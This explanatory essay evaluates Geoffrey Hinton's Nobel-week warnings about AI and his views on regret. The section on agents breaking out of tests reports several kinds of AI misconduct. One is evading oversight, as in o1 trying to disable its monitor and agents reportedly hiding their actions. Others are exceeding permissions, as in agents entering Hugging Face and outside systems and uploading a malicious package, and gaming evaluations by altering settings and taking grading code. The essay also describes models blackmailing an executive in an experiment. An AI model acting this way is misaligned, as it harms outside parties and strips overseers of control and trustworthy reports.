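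The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints, covering cloned voices and fake profiles as well as emails, and losses of $893 million. Those losses are large, but small compared with the $16.6 billion that victims lost to all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024. Hinton's banquet claim was right, but the 1,200% claim was too strong, and he had no good basis for attributing it "probably largely" to language models.

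### New viruses

Hinton's warning about viruses concerned the near future, and the evidence at the time was mostly reassuring. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 100 people the same month and found that those who used its model did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Five days before the banquet, OpenAI rated the biological risk of its new model o1 as "medium", because it could help experts but not beginners.

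The companies' own assessments became more worrying within months of the speech. Anthropic's written policy requires stricter safeguards once a model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution, because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, adding that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner to cause severe harm. The safeguards are still in place, and Anthropic offers the version with fewer biological restrictions only to organisations that apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

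Tests of knowledge help to explain the companies' caution. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) asked models and virologists difficult practical questions. The virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on this test, which it already could. The experts thought better safeguards would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

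But knowing the answers does not guarantee being able to do the laboratory work. The research group Active Site (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may help more.

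In the most literal sense, people have already used AI to create new viruses. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced working viruses whose genomes an AI model had designed. These viruses infect only bacteria and were made for medical purposes. Hinton was therefore reasonable to say "may" at the banquet, and the risk remains unresolved. Given the evidence about beginners, his prediction in the interview that it would "soon" be relatively easy to design something like Covid looks too strong.

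### Weapons that choose their targets

Hinton warned that AI may in the near future bring weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill, but such weapons may have existed for years. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed a person on its own, and the manufacturer denied that its drones worked that way.

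Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since added AI to cheap drones on a large scale. Usually a human picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming would otherwise cut the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukraine had used small groups of self-coordinating drones more than 100 times. The drones worked out when each should strike, but a human still authorised the attack.

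But human approval can mean very little. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said that a program had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check every target. If the officers were right, the program's output largely determined who was targeted, even though a person formally approved each strike. Hinton's wording does not cover this case, which may be the more common one.

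The technology has moved in the direction Hinton described, but there is still little public evidence of weapons that choose and kill people with no human involved. Governments have been slow to respond to his call for action, and cooperation has been about as hard as he expected. Eight days before the banquet, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

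### Agents that broke out of their tests

Hinton's claims about loss of control are harder to check because they concern machines that do not yet exist. In December 2024 the evidence consisted of expert opinion and a few artificial experiments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

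Five days before the banquet, the testing organisation Apollo Research published experiments in which models received a goal and then discovered that their developers wanted something else. In one experiment, o1 tried in 5% of cases to switch off the mechanism that monitored it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, where an executive planned to replace them and was having a secret affair. Some models blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of trials. But the researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, so the blackmail rates don't measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

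In July 2026 something similar happened in real life. OpenAI was testing how well agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. By OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

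Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

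METR concluded that the OpenAI agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic's models were trying to finish an assigned task and took too little care about what was real. The agents' behaviour was still wrong, but none of this means that they wanted power.

Still, the incidents are closer to Hinton's argument about sub-goals than this comparison suggests. Agents that change the settings of their own evaluation have taken some control away from the people running it, even if their only goal is a good score. According to Ma, Hinton told the *Atlantic* that the agents had also conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. If he is right, the Hugging Face attack was worse in this respect than the four cases at Anthropic, because people can correct a reckless system much more easily when it does not hide its mistakes.

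Hinton also gave the *Atlantic* a reason for some hope. He imagined an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live in a better world. Greater intelligence could thus make this kind of misunderstanding less likely. It would not fix a system that understood what people wanted but cared only about its score, and the motive METR described is close to that.

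Hinton's warning that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" therefore still holds for superintelligence. In the incidents, several leading companies failed at the easier task of containing systems that they were watching and could still switch off.

### Would a more intelligent machine want control?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is the best-known scientist to reject the warning about control. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S.", and that the models of the time were less intelligent than a cat. He argued that the models manipulate language well but do not understand the physical world and cannot really reason or plan.

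The part about reasoning has not held up well. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026). Hinton's own remark at the banquet that AI excels at human intuition rather than human reasoning is also out of date. LeCun can fairly reply that mathematics is not the physical world, but the break-ins showed that an AI that could reason and use computers would not need a body to cause trouble.

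LeCun's other argument does not depend on how capable the models are. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals such as humans because it helped them survive. Machines did not evolve, they argued, so they would not have this urge unless somebody built it in. In an online debate that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that even without a survival instinct, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that competent engineers would notice such behaviour and change the robot's objective.

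The events of 2026 give some support to both LeCun and Russell. As LeCun would expect, neither METR nor Anthropic attributed the break-ins to an urge to dominate. But the agents took access that nobody had given them because it served their task, as one would expect from Russell's argument. Engineers responded only after the agents had entered other people's systems. LeCun's confidence that engineers would correct such behaviour in time looks too high for the systems of 2026, and they would have less time with more capable ones.

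Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and they expect companies to check that a system is reliable in low-stakes settings before trusting it with anything important. Ordinary security and oversight would then handle most of the risk. The break-ins did happen during tests, which are a good place to discover such behaviour. But these tests were supposed to be sealed off, and outsiders were harmed when they were not. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on companies testing carefully, so it is open to Hinton's complaint that they are in too much of a hurry.

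### Companies and profit

Hinton's evidence in December 2024 was mainly about OpenAI, which had given its safety researchers much less computing power than it had promised. The day after the banquet, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a broader assessment in which a panel of academics graded six companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. In the July 2025 edition it rose to a C+, but none of the seven companies graded that time got above a D for its plans to control AI more intelligent than people. The grades are judgements by people who take the danger seriously, and a sceptic might have given different ones.

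Competition seems to have weakened safety testing for a time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, down from several months for an earlier one. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

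However, OpenAI has also interrupted training and shelved a model for safety reasons in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

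OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes lasting changes. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, and requires a written argument that a model is safe. It says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its willingness to hold back a finished product while rivals sell theirs suggests that it cares about more than short-term profit.

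However, the pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Ma reports that some of the further break-ins OpenAI disclosed in September took place after it had added safeguards. A company may also delay a faulty model because it fears lawsuits and lost customers, in which case the safe choice is also the profitable one. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that is profitable, popular and dangerous only in the long run. No company has clearly faced that choice in public.

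Hinton's claim that safety "will not be the top priority" for companies that pursue short-term profits was well supported in the case of OpenAI in 2024. It is too strong if it means that such companies will always put profit first when a danger is obvious. Ma reports that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic have all backed a slower pace for the most advanced models. Hinton called this better than nothing but not good enough, and wants governments to have independent evaluators test the models.

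## Why was the lecture technical and the banquet speech a warning?

Hinton lectured on Boltzmann machines because they were a large part of the work that won him the prize, and he tends to discuss them separately from the dangers of AI. He could pick his own subject for the banquet speech, and he chose to warn about those dangers. The guests included ministers and ambassadors, and he had said two months earlier that he meant to spend his time on AI safety.

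The lecture was an exception in a week when Hinton repeatedly warned about AI. In an interview recorded on 6 December, his answer about the greatest risks of AI lasts almost six minutes, much longer than the whole banquet speech, according to the running times on the Nobel website's page *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024). The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily (2024) reported that at the press conference the next day he said people need to worry seriously about keeping control of superhuman AI. He also complained that governments are "unwilling to regulate themselves" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to BSS's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation* (2024), a report from the news agency AFP, he named the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel as parties to an arms race.

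Kalvapalle describes a separate question-and-answer session in which Hinton explained what had first alarmed him. Many copies of one language model can each learn from different material and then pool the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from what the others learn. People share knowledge through sentences, which is far slower. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence than us".

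On these occasions, somebody had asked Hinton about AI's risks or its regulation. The lecture ended with applause and no questions, so nobody could raise the subject. But nobody asked him at the banquet either, and he raised it himself.

### The subject of the lecture

The obvious explanation for the technical lecture is the Nobel Foundation's rule that it must be relevant to the prize-winning work. Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, invited Hinton on stage "to tell us about the developments that led to this year's Nobel Prize". He did so, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* published the lecture in 2025 under its original title, *Boltzmann machines*.

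The rule explains the topic, but not why Hinton said nothing about danger. Laureates who have covered the science are free to spend the last minute on its consequences, and several have.

Hinton also gives this kind of talk when no rule requires it. On 25 February 2025 he spoke in Toronto on "Boltzmann Machines: Statistical Physics Meets Neural Networks", which the University of Toronto's *2025 Martin Lecture in Physics* (2025) advertised as an account of his invention and its role in speech and object recognition. On 7 April he gave a colloquium called "Boltzmann Machines" at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Ontario. He evidently likes explaining the idea to people interested in physics.

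Hinton can combine the science and the dangers in one talk, as he did in February 2024 when he gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at the University of Oxford. In "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", he explained how neural networks learn, argued that language models understand what they say, and described risks ranging from faked images to human extinction. A version of that talk would probably have satisfied the Foundation.

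The danger may also have been hard to fit into the lecture. Hinton's worries come from large language models and their ability to share what they learn, and those models use backpropagation instead of Boltzmann machines. In his half hour in Stockholm, he got as far as the speech recognition systems of 2012. To cover the danger as well, he would have had to explain a second complicated subject or state his conclusion without the reasons. At the banquet he did state it without most of the reasons, which guests expect of a three-minute speech but might have found odd in a lecture. We think the prize's subject and this difficulty are the main reasons he left the danger out of the lecture, but he does not seem to have discussed the choice in public.

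### Who was listening

The notice *Nobel Prize lectures in physics 2024* (2024) shows that the lectures were open to the public, and Hinton meant his for a general audience. So he did not simply give the science to scientists and keep the warning for everyone else.

The banquet guests differed from the lecture audience more in power than in expertise. According to *Nobel Week Stockholm 2024*, the Foundation had invited Sweden's prime minister, the speakers of its parliament, and its ministers for foreign affairs, finance, education and culture. It had also invited the ambassadors of the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the five countries that Hinton had accused three days earlier of joining an arms race. When he called for attention "from governments and international organizations", some of the people he meant were probably in the room.

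The format of the banquet speech ruled out a technical talk, because Hinton had three minutes, no slides and an audience that had just finished a three-course dinner. It allowed him to give a warning but did not require one, so the wish to give it must have been his own. Other laureates have used the same freedom very differently. According to Nobel Prize Monthly, the physicist Donna Strickland talked in 2018 about the fun of working with lasers, and in 2003 the novelist J. M. Coetzee spoke of how proud his mother would have been. Barry Marshall, who won the 2005 medicine prize for work on stomach ulcers, advised young scientists to work hard and always be nice to Swedish people.

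### Did Hinton plan it?

He had given a rough version of the banquet speech on 8 October, the day of the announcement. AI Sweden quotes him comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution in his reaction to the prize. He predicted better healthcare and "huge improvements in productivity" from people working with AI assistants, then turned to the possible bad consequences, "particularly the threat of these things getting out of control". The banquet speech also moves from assistants and productivity to the bad consequences and then to control, but it adds a list of specific harms and the complaint about companies.

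On the same day in October, he said he expected to spend his time persuading people to work on AI safety. This is the best evidence that the warning in the banquet speech was deliberate. The speech gave him a few minutes of live television with no set subject, which was a natural opportunity to do what he had announced.

Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel website, asked Hinton that day whether the prize would make a difference in this area. Hinton hoped it would make him "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He was thinking of linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition, who he said consider it "complete nonsense" to say that language models understand. The remark is easy to misread, and the introduction on the Nobel website presents it as a hope that people will take his fears more seriously.

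The two hopes are connected. Smith's question had linked Hinton's fear to his belief that the models come close to understanding, and people who think a chatbot only performs a statistical trick have less reason to expect it to outwit them. But Hinton was talking about a scientific dispute, which he did not pursue in either of his Stockholm talks. The lecture would have been the natural place to argue that neural networks understand language, and he used it instead to discuss how they might learn to see. His remark is therefore poor evidence that he planned to use the prize to issue warnings.

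In October, BetaKit asked Hinton how he reconciled the award with speaking out about the dangers of AI. He replied that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for safety. The official citation mentions only "foundational discoveries and inventions", but he may have been thinking of Moons, who had said at the announcement that the rapid development of machine learning raised concerns and that people were jointly responsible for using it safely. Her remarks didn't honour his campaign, but if he took them that way, he had no reason to think a warning would offend his hosts.

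There is less sign of a strategy for the whole week. A determined campaigner would have used the lecture too, since it was many times longer than the speech and the Foundation streamed it around the world. Hinton also discussed subjects other than danger at the banquet, where Victoria Dyring of Swedish Television interviewed him about being the only person in the room who is right and about his hobby, carpentry. He seems to have decided what to do with one speech and otherwise answered the questions people asked him.

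### Was a warning out of place?

At the award ceremony that afternoon, two speakers had already mentioned the dangers of science. Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chairs the Nobel Foundation's board, opened with an address on all the prizes. The 2024 Peace Prize had gone to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and she used it to lead into the physics prize. She said the atomic bomb is a reminder that "basic research put into practice isn't only for good". She still defended free research as the way to expand human knowledge, and called for international collaboration on AI and genetic technologies because she thought their consequences might be "unimaginable". Meetings International also quotes her as saying that it is "not blind destiny" that decides humanity's future.

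Moons then presented Hopfield and Hinton. She said neural networks can help people find fast answers and, according to BetaKit, called their safe and ethical use "our collective responsibility".

The Peace Prize ceremony in Oslo started three hours before the Nobel ceremony in Stockholm that day. In *Award ceremony speech*, Frydnes (2024) opened the Oslo ceremony with the closing appeal of a 1955 manifesto, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war might put an end to the human race.

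Hinton's remarks about misuse are similar to what the others said, but his last paragraph is less so. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Who Developed the Building Blocks of Artificial Intelligence Win Nobel Prize* (2024) reports that in October the committee described machine learning as a new item in humanity's toolbox, "which we can choose to use for good purposes". Moons's sentence at the ceremony is based on the same idea, that people control the tool and are responsible for what they do with it. Hinton spoke of "beings" that might want control for themselves, in which case responsible use would not be enough. He also blamed companies that chase short-term profits, while neither Moons nor Söderbergh Widding blamed anyone in the passages BetaKit quotes.

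The mood at the banquet was lighter than his speech. The printed programme, *The Nobel Prize Banquet 2024* (2024), describes an evening of dance and song about "the power of inspiration", with a parade for the dessert of Swedish apples. Students carrying their unions' banners then paid homage to the laureates, and Hinton was the first to speak after them.

Still, there had been grim banquet speeches before. In 1950 the American novelist William Faulkner told the guests that people had only one question left to ask: "When will I be blown up?" But he also said he refused to accept the end of man, which made his speech more consoling than Hinton's. On the same evening as Hinton, Han Kang said that reading and writing literature stand in opposition to all acts that destroy life.

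In their August 2025 newsletter, the Nobel Prize's staff wrote that Hinton "painted a dark picture" and recommended the video among a handful of memorable banquet speeches. He went further than his hosts had a few hours earlier. We conclude that he was unusually bleak for a scientist at that dinner, but that his warning was in keeping with the occasion.

### What Hopfield and Hassabis said

Hopfield shared many of Hinton's fears, but he had expressed them in October. He did not attend the press conference on 7 December. According to Kalvapalle, Hopfield's lecture, *Physics is a point of view* (2024), described how his fascination with the brain had led him to his network, and he called the emergence of mind from brain "the deepest question posed by our humanity".

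On the day of the announcement, Hopfield had spoken by video link to a gathering at Princeton, where he is an emeritus professor. He was 91 and said he had watched two powerful and potentially dangerous technologies emerge, nuclear physics and biological engineering (Fox 41 Yakima's *Nobel-winning physicist ‘unnerved’ by AI technology he helped create*). He said technologies usually have both good and bad uses, but AI disturbed him for a different reason. Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'* quotes him as saying that "as a physicist" he was "very unnerved" by something he did not understand well enough to know its limits.

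Hopfield's worry comes from the kind of physics that won him the prize. A system of many simple interacting parts can have properties that nobody would guess from the parts. His network's memories are one such property, and he thought a much larger network might have unwanted ones that were hidden. He gave the example of ice-nine, an invented form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Its makers want it to help soldiers cross mud, but it ends up freezing the oceans. Unlike Hinton, Hopfield had also signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. If he had given the banquet speech for physics, he might well have given a warning too.

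Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, took a milder position at the press conference. He said he had always wanted AI tools for scientific discovery and expected them to help with disease, energy and climate. He also expected AI to be one of the most powerful technologies people have developed, and said they must therefore take its risks very seriously. He favoured regulation but was cautious about it, because rules discussed a few years ago may no longer suit the technology. He recommended "fast and nimble regulations" that build on existing rules in areas such as healthcare and transport, and that governments can adapt as AI develops.

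Asia Business Daily reports that Hassabis agreed with Hinton, and he did agree on the need to take the risks seriously. But BSS quotes him as saying that the underlying question was what people want to use these systems for and how to make sure that everyone benefits. This is close to Moons's view of AI as a tool.

Hinton thought loss of control was harder to regulate against. In the session Kalvapalle describes, he said scientists must agree on a remedy before politicians can act on it, and that "we haven't finished the first thing yet". This helps explain why, in the banquet speech, he asked governments to deal with the short-term risks but asked only for research on the long-term one.

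Hassabis could not give the banquet guests his view, because David Baker spoke for the chemistry laureates. But *Demis Hassabis Interview* (2024) lists "What are your biggest concerns around AI?" among the questions from the Nobel organisation that he answered on 6 December, so Hinton's hosts were clearly not avoiding the subject.

### Laureates who warned before him

Scientists have used a Nobel Prize to warn about their own discoveries for more than a century, and the best-known examples come from Nobel lectures. Pierre and Marie Curie won a share of the 1903 physics prize for their research on radioactivity, and Pierre gave the lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, in June 1905. Late in the talk he described what radium does to the body. Someone who carries a small glass tube of it in a pocket for a few hours will feel nothing, but about two weeks later the skin reddens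 and a sore appears that is hard to heal. Longer exposure could cause paralysis and death.

Curie then warned that radium "could become very dangerous in criminal hands" and asked whether humanity was ready to profit from knowing the secrets of nature. His example was the powerful explosives Alfred Nobel invented, which had allowed people to do wonderful work but had also served "great criminals who lead the peoples towards war", in the translation given by Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Pierre Curie*. The American Institute of Physics notes that he ended optimistically. Like Nobel, he believed that new discoveries would bring more good than harm.

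Curie was right that radium would hurt people, but wrong about where the danger would come from. Radium's best-known victims were harmed in the course of ordinary business. They were factory workers of the 1910s and 1920s who painted luminous watch dials and used their lips to shape their brushes to a point.

Frédéric Joliot went further. He and his wife Irène Joliot-Curie, the Curies' daughter, won the 1935 chemistry prize for making new radioactive elements. They divided the lecture, and the French text in Musée Curie's *Conférence Nobel* (1935) shows that she explained the physics before he explained the chemistry. At the end of his part, *Chemical Evidence of the Transmutation of Elements* (1935), he predicted that scientists would one day bring about explosive nuclear chain reactions. He said these could release an enormous amount of usable energy, but would cause a cataclysm if they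 spread to all the elements of the planet. He suggested that such an event might explain why some stars suddenly brighten. He expected researchers to attempt the process anyway, and hoped they would take the necessary precautions.

Joliot gave this lecture three years before the discovery of nuclear fission. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *France and Fission*, his daughter Hélène Langevin-Joliot recalls the ending as a prediction of a "huge amount of energy", and the narrator calls it prophetic because France now gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Neither mentions the cataclysm. No reaction ever spread through the planet, and the atomic bomb came before the power stations. Joliot later signed the 1955 manifesto that opened the 2024 Oslo ceremony.

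Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave the most practical of these warnings on 11 December 1945. Near the end of his lecture he explained that it is easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them. He feared that people would underdose themselves, with the same result, once they could buy the drug in shops. To illustrate his moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough", he described a Mr X who takes too little for a sore throat. The surviving bacteria become resistant, and Mr X infects his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works.

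Within about three years, more than half of the staphylococcus infections studied at one London hospital were resistant to penicillin. The main cause there was the spread of strains that could already destroy the drug, rather than patients taking too little of it. Like Curie, Fleming predicted the harm more accurately than how it would happen, which is a reason to take Hinton's specific examples less literally than his general concern.

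Both of Hinton's kinds of danger had therefore appeared in Nobel lectures before he was born. Curie's warning about criminals concerned misuse. Joliot's chain reaction was a loss of control, since it would destroy the planet even if the scientists who started it meant no harm. Hinton added that the invention might have aims of its own and act against its makers to achieve them. A chain reaction cannot detect attempts to stop it, and microbes evolve resistance without planning to.

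Hinton also asked more of his listeners than Joliot or Fleming had. Joliot trusted researchers to be careful and Fleming told patients to take the full dose, while Hinton asked governments to act and scientists to begin a programme of research. He blamed companies for the danger, speaking at a banquet where two of the laureates being honoured were from Google DeepMind.

He also moved the warning out of the lecture, which made it harder for listeners to judge. Joliot's listeners had just heard how one element turns into another, so they had some basis for judging whether a chain reaction was plausible. Fleming's had heard how penicillin works. Hinton's lecture explained the science but left out the warning, so the banquet guests heard it with almost none of the science behind it. Anyone who wanted to know why a neural network might escape its makers' control had to look in the interviews.

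## Did Hinton disown his work?

Hinton has not disowned his work. At a press conference in Stockholm on 7 December 2024, the day before his lecture, he said he would do the same research again in the same circumstances. He also wished he had thought about safety earlier, and he has since sounded unhappier about how AI is turning out. Reports of his "regret" often run together four attitudes:

- guilt, or believing that the research was wrong and that he knew it at the time
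- wishing, with today's knowledge, that he had not done it
- wishing he had thought about safety sooner
- sadness at how it has turned out

A person can have any of these without the others. For example, an engineer may be very sad that an invading army later crossed their bridge and still think it was right to build it.

### From "the normal excuse" to "very sad"

The word "regret" goes back to the *New York Times* interview of 1 May 2023. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* notes that the newspaper described him as partly regretting his life's work, but this was the reporter's summary. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, quotes Hinton as saying that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". People don't usually need an excuse for something they are sure was right,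 so this is the nearest he has come to guilt. When he corrected the newspaper on Twitter the same day, he objected only to what it implied about Google.

Five months later he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that he had no regrets because the technology could do so much good, according to U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023). Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for *The New Yorker* that autumn, also said Hinton did not regret what he had done. According to *The New Yorker*, Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in their conversation.

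On 8 October 2024, the day the Academy announced the prize, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret in remarks quoted by Physics World. One is guilt over something you knew you shouldn't have done. The other is regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances, but which may not turn out well. He said his was the second kind, because his work might lead to systems that are more intelligent than people and eventually take control. Journalists interpreted these remarks in opposite ways. An AFP report in The Jordan Times said he spoke of "regret rather than success", while The Independent's *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* presented him as proud of his work.

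He made the same distinction in Stockholm. On 6 December the Nobel interviewer asked what he could have done differently, and he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that the job for now was to make systems more intelligent. At the press conference the next day he denied any "guilty regret" and said, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." But he added that his work "might have been unfortunate", because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He expressed no regret in the banquet speech three days later.

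A year later, TMTPost, a Chinese technology publisher, published an interview in which its chairperson asked Hinton whether he regretted his part in AI. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, reports that he again denied guilty regret. He said he had expected AI to be mainly good, for instance in healthcare and education, and "wasn't very aware of the risks". But he did "regret a bit" in the sense that he found it "very unfortunate" that AI was arriving faster than expected, because people may not have enough time to work out how to coexist with it.

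Hinton told BBC Newsnight, "It makes me very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff", according to Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*. He added that AI was now extremely dangerous and that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. A summary on the website Stellar Moments dates the interview to 20 January 2026.

### Did his position change?

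Hinton's sadness seems to have grown. His wording went from "might have been unfortunate" in December 2024 to "very unfortunate" a year later and "very sad" in January 2026. The interviewers asked different questions, so the exact words are weak evidence, but the trend fits his view of the pace of AI. He told Zhao that the money and talent going into the field would probably bring superintelligence even sooner than he had expected. He is also sad partly because other people don't take the danger seriously, which he could feel without thinking any less of his own research.

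Hinton's position on guilt has barely changed. The "normal excuse" he gave in 2023 suggests he felt some guilt. He has since denied it several times, although "I don't feel that guilty", which he told Zhao, is a little weaker than a full denial. His wish that he had worried sooner was already implicit in the word "latecomer" in 2023.

It is harder to say whether he wishes he had never done the work. He told Zhao that he would do the same again "with the same knowledge I had then", which leaves open what he would do knowing what he knows now. The Newsnight remark suggests that part of him might choose differently, but his answer on *60 Minutes* suggests the opposite. He expects AI to bring great benefits but also sees a real chance that it will wipe out humanity, so he may be unable to decide.

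In other respects, Hinton has not acted as if he had renounced his field. His departure from Google was not a rejection of it either, since he told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and chose the timing so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times*. The photographer who wrote *New Heroes: Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) visited him in Toronto and found "no sense that he regretted the work".

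Hinton's interviews in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about what people should do next. Ma reports that in September he told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and that it isn't meant to stop people from developing AI or getting rich from it. In a podcast interview on 6 October, he argued that AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to reject it because of its risks, according to Huxiu's Chinese account, *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He had also gone back to research with AI's help. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, work that would once have taken him about a week.

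In November he sounded more alarmed. In the Channel 4 News article *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down, and quotes him as seeing "a significant chance" that it will exterminate humanity. That position does not fit perfectly with the image of a steering wheel and no brakes. But wanting to slow AI in 2026 does not mean he wishes he had never worked on neural networks.

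### What did he know, and when?

Hinton's phrase "in the same circumstances" is a strong defence of his work on Boltzmann machines. The networks of 1985 solved only toy problems, and Hinton recalled in October 2024 that most AI researchers were "very confident that these things were just a waste of time", according to CJME. A warning that these networks might one day take over would have sounded absurd.

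In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Wright (2026) doubts that Hinton foresaw much more than his critics did. Wright remembers him as an exuberant advocate of an unfashionable research programme. Almost everyone then assumed that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine, but today's language models learn them through training to predict the next word. Wright thinks this was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that neither Hinton nor anyone else fully grasped it until much later.

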